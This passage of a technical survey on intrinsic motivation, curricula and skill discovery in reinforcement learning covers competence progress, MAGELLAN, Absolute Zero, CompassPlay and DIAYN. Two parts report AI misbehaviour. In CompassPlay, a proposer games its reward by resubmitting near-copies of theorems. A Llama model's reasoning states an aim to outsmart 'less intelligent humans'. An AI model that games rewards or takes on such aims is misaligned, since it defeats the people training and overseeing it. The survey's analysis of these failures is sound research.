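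The most successful predictor, which Santucci and colleagues call the task predictor, made one forecast before each trial: the probability P that the arm would touch the target. The selector received a reward of 1 − P if the arm touched the target and 0 if it missed. If the arm succeeds in half of its attempts and the predictor has learned this, each success gives a reward of 0.5, so the average reward per trial is 0.25. At 98% success the average is about 0.02, and for an unreachable target it is 0. The reward resembles the one Barto and colleagues used for salient events in 2004.

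The other success predictors did worse because their forecasts did not track the arm's ability. Two learned so slowly that they still underestimated its chance of success on easy goals long after it had mastered them. The temporal-difference versions learned to predict success before the arm could reliably achieve it, so the reward faded too soon. The task predictor could not use the arm's posture to predict success, and its forecast could rise only as fast as the success rate. Its best run took about 50,000 trials. Even its worst run reached 95%, unlike that of any other raw-error signal.

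Santucci and colleagues also rewarded the selector for *improvement* in each predictor's error, measured by comparing the average error over two successive periods of 40 time steps. Improvement is usually preferred because raw error can keep rewarding a goal that the agent can't get better at. If a target moved so unpredictably that the arm only ever hit it half the time, raw error would keep yielding 0.25 per trial, while improvement would yield nothing on average. But the targets in this experiment stayed put, so once an expert had learned, it succeeded reliably and the raw error disappeared by itself. Improvement was a weaker and noisier signal, and it was more sensitive to the predictor's learning rate. The task predictor again came first among the improvement signals, but it needed about 150,000 trials even at a favourable learning rate. Improvement did help the two slow predictors,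 because a constant error yields no reward and the selector can move on.

The result is good evidence that a signal for building skills should track success at those skills. It is weaker evidence for using raw error rather than progress, since the experiment left out the kind of randomness that progress handles better. The main benefit was speed, as random choice eventually reached 93%. Santucci and colleagues acknowledge that supplying all the targets in advance is a strong limitation. They also supplied the success signals, and because each target had its own expert, practising one skill could not damage another.

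### CURIOUS and the problem of forgetting

A single network can share what it learns between skills, but training on one skill can erase another. In *CURIOUS*, Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018) used competence progress to manage both effects. Their simulated arm faces two cubes on a table and chooses among four kinds of goal, which they call modules: moving its gripper to a point, pushing a cube to a point, lifting a cube to a point, and stacking one cube on the other.

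In one episode out of ten, the agent tests itself on a random module, without the random variations it normally adds to explore. Its competence at a module is the share of successes in its last l tests. Progress, LP, is that share minus the share in the l tests before. With N modules, the agent picks module i with probability

p_i = ε/N + (1 − ε) |LP_i| / Σ_j |LP_j|,

where ε is the fraction of choices it makes at random. With invented values of ε = 0.2 and progress of 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the four modules get 5%, 65%, 25% and 5% of the practice.

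The same probabilities determine which memories the network trains on. An attempt to lift a cube may include a useful push, so the agent can relabel the episode with pushing as the goal and calculate the reward it would have earned. This lets it train on a module without attempting it again.

In a typical run, the arm mastered reaching within about 10,000 episodes and then learned to push. It made little progress on lifting or stacking until about episode 35,000. Around episode 80,000 it began to forget how to lift, and its measured progress on lifting turned negative. Because the agent chose what to practice by the absolute value of its progress, it went back to practicing lifting.

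A single run is only an illustration, so Colas and colleagues also caused a failure on purpose. They trained agents on four modules, including one for pushing the second cube, and shifted that cube's perceived position after 237,500 episodes. Agents that chose modules by progress regained 95% of their earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for agents that chose at random. In another test, they added up to seven impossible modules, such as pushing cubes that moved randomly out of reach. With seven, an agent that chooses at random spends only 4/11 of its practice on goals it can achieve. The advantage of choosing by progress grew as they added more impossible modules.

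An agent rewarded for progress receives a reward only while it is learning. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, contrasts this with hunger, which goes away after a meal and later returns. An intrinsic reward for learning something tends to disappear permanently unless the agent forgets what it learned. The best choice of goal therefore keeps changing, and the agent can choose badly if it relies on old estimates of its progress.

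### Noise, delay and near misses

An agent has to estimate progress from a limited number of attempts. Suppose it has a 50% chance of success at some goal, however much it practises. With a score of 1 for success, 0 for failure and a window of four attempts, the SAGG-RIAC formula gives an average interest of about 0.19, almost as high as that of the improving region in the earlier example. True progress is zero, but chance makes the two halves of the window differ, and the formula takes the absolute value, so positive and negative differences do not cancel out. A window of 40 attempts reduces the average to about 0.06, but the agent then needs ten times as many attempts to fill the window and takes longer to notice that something has changed.

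Colas and colleagues report this delay in CURIOUS, which estimates progress from moving averages. The agent keeps practising modules it has already mastered and is slow to detect when a new one becomes learnable. They suggest better statistical estimates as a remedy.

Dropping the absolute value would let random gains and losses cancel on average, but the agent would then ignore skills that are getting worse. *Subjective functions* (2025) moves in this direction by proposing that an agent seek goals it expects to produce *positive* prediction errors, meaning results better than it predicted.

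A score that records only success or failure also misses improvement before the first success. CURIOUS would record no progress for a child who fails at twenty drum rolls but comes closer each time. SAGG-RIAC would detect the improvement because it measures distance from the goal, but for many goals nobody has a sensible measure of distance. *TEACH* (2025) argues that some progress-based methods are hard to apply directly when an episode starts from a random state and yields only success or failure. It proposes choosing goals by how much the agent's learning has varied over recent time steps.

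Reinforcement learning already produces an error signal while the agent learns, and estimating progress from it would avoid separate tests. The evidence for this method is mixed. In the comparison with eight targets, Santucci and colleagues found that each expert's own learning error guided the selector about as well as most other improvement signals. But Colas and colleagues cite a 2018 study of many-goal learning in which selecting goals by progress estimated from such errors worked no better than selecting them at random.

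Estimating progress is harder still for agents that adapt to a new task within a few attempts. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) notes that progress measures normally use the agent's immediate performance. For adaptive agents, it suggests comparing their current performance after adapting with their performance after adapting earlier in training, but leaves testing this to future work. Immediate performance would miss the progress of an agent that fails its first attempt at a new kind of lock as often as before, but now needs three attempts to open it instead of thirty.

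### Goals that depend on one another

To practise putting a lid on a jar, a robot first has to pick up the lid. Once it can do that reliably, it makes no more progress at picking up lids, so if it chooses goals only by progress, it has no reason to pick one up. It may then be unable to practise closing jars, even though it would learn a great deal from doing so.

In *Autonomous Open-Ended Learning of Interdependent Tasks*, Santucci, Cartoni and colleagues (2019) compared three ways of choosing goals, using a simulated humanoid robot that lights up six spheres by touching them. GRAIL keeps one running average of progress per goal. C-GRAIL keeps a separate average for each situation, such as "sphere c is lit". M-GRAIL also accounts for which goals a choice will make available next.

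In the first experiment, three spheres could light up only when a certain condition held, and the other three only when it didn't. The condition changed at random between trials. C-GRAIL learned all six in about 2,000 trials. After 4,000 trials, GRAIL was good at only two, because it kept attempting spheres that could not light up at the time.

In the second experiment, sphere f could be lit only if c was already lit, and a only if f was. The spheres went dark again after every four trials. C-GRAIL learned that a was worth practising when f was lit, but after mastering c and f it had no incentive to light them. It became good at all six spheres only at the very end of the 1,500 rounds, whereas M-GRAIL had mastered them after about 975.

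M-GRAIL uses *Q-learning*, a standard method in which a choice's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best choice that follows. Suppose practising a yields progress of 0.2, c and f yield none, and the discount factor is 0.9. If we ignore anything that happens after a, lighting f is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and lighting c is worth 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.162. The robot now has a reason to use skills it has already mastered.

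Rewarding progress on a goal works only after the robot has reached that goal often enough to discover that it can improve. Q-learning cannot pass back the value of a goal the robot has never had a chance to practise. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) compares its method with absolute learning progress, which it treats as the conventional approach, and adds an estimate of how much each task could help with later tasks.

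### A robot with nine kilobytes

Most of these results come from simulation, where a robot can fail hundreds of thousands of times with little consequence. In *tinyDSM*, Kobelrausch, Miedler and Jantsch (2026) tested a related approach on a physical 150-gram robot with two motors. The software takes up about 9 kilobytes, not counting the external camera system that tracks the robot.

The robot has five skills to learn: driving straight, turning on the spot, driving a set distance, turning by a set angle, and tracing a square. Each skill has a fitness between 0 and 1 and counts as learned at 0.95. Kobelrausch and colleagues drew a diagram showing which skills must come first. The robot practises the available skill with the highest product of novelty, progress and difficulty.

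The robot learned the basic movements in about four and a half minutes and was driving squares within 15 minutes. In another run, Kobelrausch and colleagues loaded it with 380 grams after six and a half minutes. Its movements over set distances and angles became inaccurate, their fitness dropped, and the robot went back to practising them. It relearned both in about nine minutes.

However, the term that Kobelrausch and colleagues call progress measures how good a skill is now, not competence progress, which is how fast the skill is changing. Below the fitness threshold of 0.95, the term equals 80 × fitness / 0.95 + 20, so a skill stuck at 0.9 gets about 96, while one that has just climbed from 0.1 to 0.3 gets about 45. The term drops sharply once a skill passes the threshold, so the extra weight revived the robot's interest by pushing two skills back below it. Boredom comes from the novelty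 term, which shrinks by 10% each time the robot uses a skill and slowly recovers while the skill is unused.

Once squares became available, the robot mostly drove squares for the rest of the run. Kobelrausch and colleagues intended it to favour complex skills, but the square is a fixed sequence of the other movements with nothing of its own to learn. A measure of actual change would have given little reward for squares beyond what came from noise and the gradual improvement of those movements.

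Performance is also sensitive to the balance between the terms. In simulation, Kobelrausch and colleagues tried six settings and scored each for skill, variety of practice and avoidance of neglect. Their standard setting scored 0.67, but the score fell to 0.40 when they made novelty recover about three times as fast, because the robot left some skills unpractised for long periods.

The robot does not have to work out the order of its skills, as M-GRAIL did, because people have already written in the diagram that driving straight comes before driving a set distance. But the robot can become good only at the five skills in the diagram, because it cannot add a sixth by itself.

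## Where the goals come from, and what language models add

The designers of the nine-kilobyte robot gave it an aim for each of its five skills and a way to tell whether it had succeeded. To add a sixth skill, it would have needed a new aim and a way to judge success at it. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as this pair: a compact code for the aim, such as the coordinates of a point, and a function that measures the agent's progress towards it.

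In the robot experiments described so far, people chose both the kinds of goals and the tests for reaching them. Baranes and Oudeyer used positions as the goals and distance as the test, so SAGG-RIAC could learn which positions were within reach but could never set itself the goal of stacking something. CURIOUS had four modules, each with a test written by its designers. A reward for competence progress depends on these choices because an agent needs a score to detect its own improvement. The designer no longer writes a reward for each task but still decides what kinds of goals the agent can pursue.

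Colas and colleagues call agents *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end", if they generate and pursue their own goals. Agents can be autotelic to different degrees. An agent might learn how to represent its goals, which representations stand for real possibilities, which goal to try next, and how to judge its own success. Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it at least selects its own goals, which SAGG-RIAC and CURIOUS both do.

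### Goals imagined from camera images

Specifying goals as coordinates for a robot that has only a camera requires a vision system that finds each object, and a fixed list of coordinates does not suit a table where the number of objects changes. A picture of the desired scene avoids both problems, but comparing pictures pixel by pixel is a poor test of success. Once a white puck on a black table is far enough from its target that the two outlines don't overlap, moving it farther away doesn't change the pixel difference.

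Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, had the robot learn its own code for images. Their method, RIG, first collects pictures while the robot moves at random. It then trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from that list. The training also arranges the codes so that a randomly drawn one usually corresponds to a plausible picture. To practise, the robot draws a random code z_g as its goal and receives the reward

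r = −‖e(s) − z_g‖,

where e(s) is the code for what the camera now sees. The reward is 0 when the codes match and falls as they move apart. After training, a person can show the robot a photograph of the desired scene, and the robot uses the photograph's code as its goal.

A physical arm learned to reach positions shown in photographs after about an hour of practice. It also learned to push a puck to within an average of 4.5 centimetres of its target over 15 tests, compared with 14.9 centimetres for a method that worked directly on pixels. In a simulated task with two pucks, RIG even beat a version that knew the pucks' true positions. Nair and colleagues suspect that the reward based on true positions had local optima, where learning gets stuck because no small change in behaviour helps.

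However, an autoencoder learns to rebuild the whole picture, including parts the robot cannot affect. Suppose the code has only two numbers, one for the puck's position and one for the brightness of the room. The robot imagines a goal of (3, 4), with the puck at 3 on a sunny day, but the room is dim and the current code is (0, 0). The distance to the goal is 5. A perfect push brings the code to (3, 0), which is still 4 away from the goal. If the robot instead does nothing and the sun comes out, the code becomes (0, 4), which is only 3 away, so the robot earns more reward than it would for a perfect push.

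The imagined goal may also be impossible at the time. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) points out that RIG assumes the robot can reach every state in its data at any time. A robot that has practised with a red puck on some days and a blue one on others may try to move the blue puck when only the red one is on the table. Colas and colleagues describe methods that address such problems by measuring similarity only in what the agent controls, or by favouring goals that involve things it can control. RIDE's inverse model has much the same purpose.

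### Goals in words

Even with a good code for images, the agent's goals stay close to what it has already seen, because the autoencoder learns to produce pictures like those in its data. Goals written as sentences are easier to recombine. An agent that knows the goals "push the red ball" and "lift the blue box" can form "lift the red ball" even if it has never seen the ball in the air. IMAGINE composes new goals this way, and Colas and colleagues report that this improved its exploration and its ability to handle unfamiliar goals.

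A sentence can also leave out detail. A picture of a cylinder in a drawer includes the lighting and the position of everything else on the table, while "put the cylinder in the drawer" specifies only where the cylinder should go. Some goals would be hard to express in a single picture, such as sorting whatever objects are present by size, or opening one door only after another.

The difficulty is then deciding whether a scene satisfies the sentence. IMAGINE learned to do this from verbal descriptions of what it had done while exploring, so it relied on an outside source for the meanings of the words. Recombining words also produces nonsense as easily as useful goals. An agent that can generate "grow the plant" and "grasp the chair" can also generate "grow the chair", and may waste a lot of time attempting it.

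### MAGELLAN

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) studied how a language-model agent could choose among a huge number of such goals. Its environment, Little-Zoo, is a text-only world in which the agent moves between objects, picks them up and combines them. The agent can grow plants, then plant-eating animals, and then carnivores. Each goal pairs an instruction with a starting scene, and an instruction may be possible in one scene but impossible in another. For example, "Grow lion" is impossible in a scene without water, because the agent needs water to grow plants.

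Gaven and colleagues sampled 25,000 goals from about 20 million for the main experiment. Of these, 80% (20,000) are impossible, 16% involve grasping something, 3.2% growing a plant, 0.7% growing a herbivore and 0.1% (about 25) growing a carnivore. Training lasted 500,000 episodes, an average of 20 attempts per goal, so an agent that keeps a separate record for each goal learns very little about its progress on any of them.

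MAGELLAN instead trains a copy of the agent's language model, with a small network on top, to read a goal and predict the agent's chance of achieving it. The predictor learns from the results of recent episodes. It represents similar goals in similar ways, so an attempt at one goal changes its predictions for others like it. The system also keeps older versions of the predictor and estimates competence progress as the size of the change between old and new predictions. If the older version gives a goal a chance of 0.3 and the current one gives it 0.5, the estimated progress is 0.2, even if the agent has never tried that goal. The agent chooses some goals at random, and this share falls from 100% to 20% over training. It chooses the rest with probability proportional to their estimated progress.

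Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with choosing goals at random, with keeping a separate record for each goal, and with keeping records for groups of goals that experts had defined. They ran each method eight times. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach a success rate of at least 90% in all four categories. The version with expert groups learned faster, partly because the experts had put all the impossible goals into one group. When exploring at random, that version picks one of five groups, so it lands on an impossible goal a fifth of the time, compared with four-fifths of the time for MAGELLAN.

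On goals that the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the expert groups. Separate records were off by 0.53 because their estimate for any untried goal is 0. MAGELLAN was least accurate on carnivores, with an error of 0.30.

The agent learned to group similar goals, such as the achievable plant goals, by succeeding and failing at them. Before training, the language model's codes for the goals showed no visible grouping, and freezing the model gave poor results. But Little-Zoo supplied the goals and determined whether the agent had achieved them. The language model was also very small, with 248 million parameters, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from their results to open-ended learning in the real world.

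### A model that sets its own exercises

A language model can also write the tasks. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model in two roles. As the proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. As the solver, it has to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several input-output examples. Python then checks the answer. The process started from one program that returns its input unchanged.

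The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

The proposer gets no reward if the solver fails in all eight attempts or succeeds in all eight. If the solver succeeds in two of them, its success rate s is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.75. The formula gives the highest reward for exercises that the solver rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours moderate difficulty. One success in eight gives 0.875, while four in eight give 0.5.

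Zhao and colleagues use this reward to stand in for expected improvement, but it rewards difficulty rather than competence progress. Suppose the proposer writes a program that performs a calculation too long for the solver to follow and then outputs a number from 1 to 4. The solver guesses and is right a quarter of the time, so the proposer gets a reward of about 0.75 for an exercise that teaches nothing. Zhao and colleagues reject programs that give different outputs when run twice, but the solver can still be right by chance. Colas and colleagues had noted the same weakness in earlier methods that favour goals of intermediate difficulty.

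Still, the training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 40.2 to 50.4 on a set of coding and mathematics benchmarks. The best earlier model of its type and size scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 examples that people had collected. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though all the exercises were about programs. Larger models gained more from the training.

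Most of this improvement apparently came from practising on exercises that Python could check, not from rewarding the proposer. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, starting from a related model, the final average was 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they trained the proposer too. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the comparison with other benchmarks. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty raised the coding average from 55.0 to 56.9, but the mathematics average was 47.7 with the reward and 48.0 without it. The solver-only figures come from a single run, so the small difference in mathematics could be due to chance.

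### Better exercises and harder worlds

Two exercises can be equally hard but differ greatly in what they teach. The most direct way to measure the difference is to train on them. *CompassPlay* describes a method called SOAR that trains a copy of the solver on a group of exercises, tests the copy on reference problems, and rewards the proposer for the gain. This is close to a reward for competence progress, but it takes a lot of compute. A reimplementation used 109 hours of GPU time for 20 training steps.

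*CompassPlay* estimates the benefit without the extra training. For each exercise, it calculates the direction in which a training step on the solution would shift the solver's weights, and compares this with the direction that would most improve the solver on a set of reference problems. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. With 32 mathematics problems as the reference, this reward led to averages of 58.4 in coding and 50.4 in mathematics, compared with 56.9 and 47.7 for the reward for difficulty. A run of 200 steps took 95 GPU-hours.

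In a second experiment, the proposer learned to exploit the reward by copying. The models worked on mathematical theorems, and a program called Lean checked the proofs. The proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the direction for that proof served as the reference. Proposing the same theorem again was an easy way to match it, and by the 75th round, 96% of the eligible proposals were close copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying. The system then solved as many target theorems as one rewarded for difficulty, with 40% less GPU time.

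Exercises about programs are unusually easy to set, because running the code in Python gives the answer at once. In a simulated house or a set of phone apps, a proposer may have to explore before it can tell which tasks are possible. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer therefore explores, announces a task and carries it out. The system saves the resulting state, and the solver starts from the same situation and succeeds if it reaches a matching state. The task is guaranteed to be possible because the proposer has already done it.

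The proposer also marks intermediate steps. If the solver fails but completes two steps out of four, it gets a reward of 0.5. Without this partial reward, every failed attempt at a hard task would score 0, and the training method, which compares attempts with one another, would have nothing to learn from. The proposer's own reward for difficulty is 1 − |2s − 1|, which peaks at a success rate of one half:

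| Solver's success rate | Absolute Zero's reward to the proposer | Explorer-Zero's reward for difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The proposer gets extra reward for marking more steps and using more kinds of action. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 59.67% of the tasks. The best competing method in which models set their own tasks reached 51.93%, and ordinary training on tasks written by people reached 62.65%. AppWorld's creators spent five months producing the data, so coming within three points of that result without their training tasks saves considerable work.

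### Who decides what counts as success

Zhao and colleagues write that their approach "requires no human supervision and learns entirely through self-interaction". This is accurate in that no person wrote the exercises or marked the answers, which Python checked instead. But people chose Python, the three types of exercise and the formula for difficulty, and the base model had already learned from a great deal of human writing and code.

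The systems differ in which parts they leave to the agent:

| System | What determines the possible goals | How the agent chooses among them | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGG-RIAC | A space of positions that people defined | Competence progress | Distance from the goal |
| RIG | An autoencoder trained on the robot's own images | At random | Distance between the autoencoder's codes |
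| MAGELLAN | A list of instructions and scenes | Predicted competence progress | The environment |
| Absolute Zero | Three types of exercise about programs | A proposer rewarded for difficulty | Python |
| Explorer-Zero | Whatever the proposer can do in the environment | A proposer rewarded for difficulty, number of steps and variety | A match with a saved state, by rules written for each environment |

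A reward can be intrinsic even when an external checker determines it. Baldassarre treats a robot's motivation as extrinsic when it serves the user's goals. Whether a drum makes a sound depends on the outside world, but a child can still play it for its own sake. Absolute Zero's proposer is similar, since its reward depends on how often the solver succeeds and not on what the exercise is about. CompassPlay's coding experiment is less clear-cut, because somebody decided that the model should get better at mathematics and supplied 32 problems to steer it there.

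Absolute Zero has no assigned task, but it has an external test of success, which limits what the model can try to become good at. Python can check whether a predicted output is correct, but not whether an explanation is clear. Liu and colleagues mention another 2026 system, J-Zero, that uses a learned judge for open-ended tasks. Zhao and colleagues are wary of learned judges because a model can find answers that score well without being good. RIG's autoencoder is also a learned judge, and a change in the weather can mislead it.

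Even a reliable checker can miss problems outside what it checks. One Llama model trained with Absolute Zero wrote in its reasoning that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The Python check did not flag this because it only compares answers. Zhao and colleagues call the statement an "uh-oh moment" and say that such systems still need oversight.

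### Judging one's own learning

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that lasting self-improvement requires both good exercises and an agent that assesses what it can do, plans what to learn and how, and judges whether the plan worked. In most current systems, people fix these decisions in advance. A fixed procedure may fail when the agent moves to a new kind of task, just as a method for practising written reasoning would probably fail for learning to juggle. It may also stop being useful as the agent improves, since an advanced athlete needs different coaching from a beginner.

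Liu and van der Schaar compare two earlier systems. STaR trains a language model on its own reasoning whenever the reasoning leads to a known correct answer, but the model doesn't control what or how it learns. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, keeps track of its skills and uses that record to decide what to learn next. It did better than a version that followed an expert's curriculum. But Voyager never changes its method of learning, and the two systems do such different things that comparing them proves little. Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that their hypothesis still needs systematic tests.

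Absolute Zero improved a great deal with a fixed procedure, and its strength arguably lies in not letting the model mark its own work. This is a good argument for external marking, but Liu and van der Schaar are mainly concerned with judging what is worth learning and whether the learning is going well. A student can plan her own revision and still have someone else mark the exam. MAGELLAN works roughly like this, since it predicts its own progress while the environment determines whether it succeeded.

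The harder objection is that an agent may also judge its own learning badly. Liu and van der Schaar cite evidence that models' ability to solve problems can outpace their ability to evaluate the solutions. They use this to argue against fixed procedures, but it is also a reason not to hand more of the evaluation to the model. CompassPlay's copied theorems are another warning, because the proposer learned to exploit a reward that estimated how useful each exercise would be for learning. Liu and van der Schaar favour sharing these decisions between people and agents, with oversight that develops as the agents do.

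*Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes rewarding an agent for being able to reshape its own knowledge. In its Minecraft example, an agent that seeks control over its surroundings builds a fortress suited to the forest, which doesn't help it when it moves to a desert, while an agent with general knowledge of materials and construction can build a new shelter there. The paper illustrates the proposal with an imagined agent that learns melodies and collects reusable musical patterns, but reports no experiment. This agent considers keeping a new pattern only if the pattern has helped it play a melody that someone assigned.

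## Learning skills that can be told apart

An agent that sets its own goals needs a way to tell whether it has reached them, such as a measure of distance, an autoencoder or a Python program. *Skill discovery*, which trains a set of different skills without task rewards, only needs a way to tell the skills apart. The agent receives an arbitrary label, such as a number from 1 to 4, and earns a reward when its behavior reveals the label. If the robot arm above its four drum pads happens to strike pad 3 slightly more often under label 3, the reward strengthens that tendency, although nobody assigned that pad to that label. After enough training, anyone who hears pad 3 can be sure that the label is 3.

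### From mutual information to a reward

The aim is to maximise the mutual information between the label Z and the states S that the agent visits while following it. This is H(Z) − H(Z | S), the uncertainty about the label that the states remove. As an average over labels and the states they lead to, it is

I(S; Z) = E[log p(z | s) − log p(z)].

The agent knows p(z), because that is how often training picks each label. It does not know p(z | s), the probability that label z is the one running when the agent is in state s. To calculate it, the agent would have to know how often every skill visits every state, and these frequencies change whenever the policy does. Skill discovery therefore trains a *discriminator*, a classifier q(z | s) that sees the state and guesses the label. With the guess in place of the unknown probability, the reward is

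r = log q(z | s) − log p(z).

With four equally likely skills, p(z) is 1/4 and −log₂ p(z) is 2 bits. The reward then depends only on the probability that the discriminator gives to the right label:

| Probability given to the right label | Reward in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.49 |
| 0.25 (no better than chance) | 0 |
| 0.1 | −1.32 |

The average reward equals the true mutual information minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from p(z | s) to q(z | s), which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. This divergence is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so the average reward can never exceed the true mutual information.

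Suppose each state belongs to just one skill, so the true mutual information is 2 bits, but the discriminator always assigns the right label a probability of only 0.7. The average reward is then 1.49 bits, which understates the agent's success by 0.51 bits. An overconfident discriminator also gives too low an estimate. Suppose that in each state one label has a true probability of 0.7 and each of the others has 0.1, so the true mutual information is 0.64 bits. If the discriminator assigns 0.97 to the most likely label and 0.01 to each of the others, the reward is 1.96 bits when that label is right and −4.64 bits when it is wrong, and the average is just below zero.

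The reward is a lower bound on the mutual information, so the discriminator and the policy can both be trained to maximize it. A better discriminator brings the bound closer to the mutual information, which the policy can then raise by improving.

### Variational Intrinsic Control

In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) used this bound to look for all the different things an agent can reliably do from a given state. Their agent picks a label, follows the corresponding policy until it ends, and receives its reward in the final state. The discriminator receives the first and last states but not the states between them. After each attempt, the discriminator learns from the true label, and the agent becomes more likely to pick labels that earned a high reward from that starting state. This system led Lintunen and colleagues to place empowerment under skill use.

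In a small grid world, the agent had 30 labels and, at each step, a 20% chance of being pushed in a random direction. The labels were chosen equally often during training, and the agent learned to associate each one with a different patch of the grid.

The method was hard to scale. When Gregor and colleagues replaced the simple linear learner with neural networks, it failed until they alternated between training the policy with the reward fixed and training the reward with the policy fixed. With a continuous range of labels, only some runs succeeded. They also found that the reward discourages exploration. When the agent enters a new part of the world, the discriminator has no training data from it and will probably predict the wrong label, so the agent gets little reward and learns to avoid the area.

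Their second algorithm has no separate labels. One network chooses the actions, and another is trained to infer each action from the agent's observations along the way and its final observation. The total reward, in nats, is roughly the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. In a 25 × 25 grid with four rooms, the reward averaged 6.0 nats, or about 403 places. In a smaller grid with three blocks to push, it reached 7.1 nats, or about 1,200 arrangements.

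Another test shows that this quantity leaves out what the agent can't control. The agent saw pictures of two handwritten digits and could raise or lower either digit, but the picture shown for each digit was random. There were 60,000² possible pairs of pictures but only 100 pairs of digits, and the agent's score corresponded to 99.5 outcomes.

Whether a skill can react to events also matters. In a noisy version of the four-room grid, an agent that watched where it was going could reliably reach about 46 places in 25 steps, while an agent that saw only its starting point and destination could reach about 5. However, *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) showed that randomness biases the reward in the second algorithm, which can then settle on a poor solution.

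### DIAYN

In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) made the idea work on simulated bodies with many joints. Their method, DIAYN, picks a label z at random at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. At every step, the discriminator predicts the label from the current state s alone, and the policy receives log q(z | s) − log p(z) as its reward. Both networks then update. A reward at every step gives the policy much more to learn from than a single reward at the end.

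The discriminator receives states but not actions. A robot can grip a cup gently or firmly without moving it, and an onlooker could not tell the difference, so DIAYN doesn't treat these as different skills.

DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can. The full objective is

H(Z) − H(Z | S) + α H(A | S, Z),

where the last term is the randomness of the actions A within a skill, and α is 0.1. A skill that moves unpredictably and must still be recognisable has to keep its distance from the others, or it will stumble into their territory. In a test with a point moving in a box, a small α gave skills that travelled far but left much of the box unexplored. A larger α spread them out more, and a still larger one made them hard to tell apart.

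DIAYN picks all labels equally often, so log p(z) is a constant, but subtracting it from the reward still matters when episodes can end early. The simulated hopper's episode ends when it falls over. With four skills and a discriminator that gives the correct one a probability of 0.7, each step would earn −0.51 without the subtraction (using base-2 logs), and the best policy would be to fall over at once. Subtracting log p(z) raises the reward to 1.49 per step, so staying up earns more.

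Eysenbach and colleagues fixed p(z) because learning it made the agent collapse onto a few skills. A skill that is slightly easier to recognise gets more reward, so the agent picks it more often and it improves further, while neglected skills never catch up. The team measured this collapse with the effective number of skills, e raised to the power H(Z), which equals 50 when an agent uses 50 skills equally often. In their version of Variational Intrinsic Control, learning p(z) cut this number about tenfold.

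Without any task reward, the half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. The hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. The four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk along many curves, but never in a straight line. None of the ant's skills scored better than standing still on its usual task reward, which favours running forward and penalises effort.

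The designers still chose the number of skills, the length of an episode and the information given to the discriminator. The last choice has a large effect. If the discriminator receives only the ant's centre of mass, for example, skills have to differ in where the ant goes, not just in its leg positions. In one experiment by Eysenbach and colleagues, where the ant had to visit a series of points, this restriction improved the results.

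### Choosing which skill to practise

Picking labels uniformly prevents collapse, but the agent then practises skills the discriminator already recognises as much as skills that are improving quickly. *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL* (Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger, 2024) combines skill discovery with the learning-progress idea behind CURIOUS. Its agent favours skills whose practice is making the discriminator more accurate.

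At each step, the error for the skill in use is 1 − q, where q is the probability the discriminator assigns to that skill. The error for every other skill is the probability the discriminator assigns to it. Diversity Progress is the average error over all skills a little while ago minus the average now. Suppose there are four skills, and the discriminator used to assign 0.4 to the right one and 0.2 to each of the others. The errors were 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which average 0.3. If it now assigns 0.7 to the right one and 0.1 to each of the others, the average error is 0.15, so Diversity Progress is 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15.

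Lintunen and colleagues average the discriminator's error over all the skills so that practising one can earn credit for making others easier to recognise. But the discriminator's probabilities add up to 1, so the errors for the other skills always add up to the error for the skill in use. That error is 1 − q, where q is the probability the discriminator gives the skill in use, so the average over N skills is 2(1 − q)/N. In practice, the measure tracks how much better the discriminator has become at recognising the skill in use.

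In three environments with 20 skills and five runs each, the choice of skills did not collapse. On the half-cheetah, a plot after 100 rounds of training showed the skills separating earlier than DIAYN's, which also separated eventually. This evidence is modest because it comes from looking at a plot, not from measuring the difference in speed. The agent counts only improvement, but Lintunen and colleagues plan to test the absolute value of progress, which made CURIOUS go back to lifting cubes.

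### Skills that barely move

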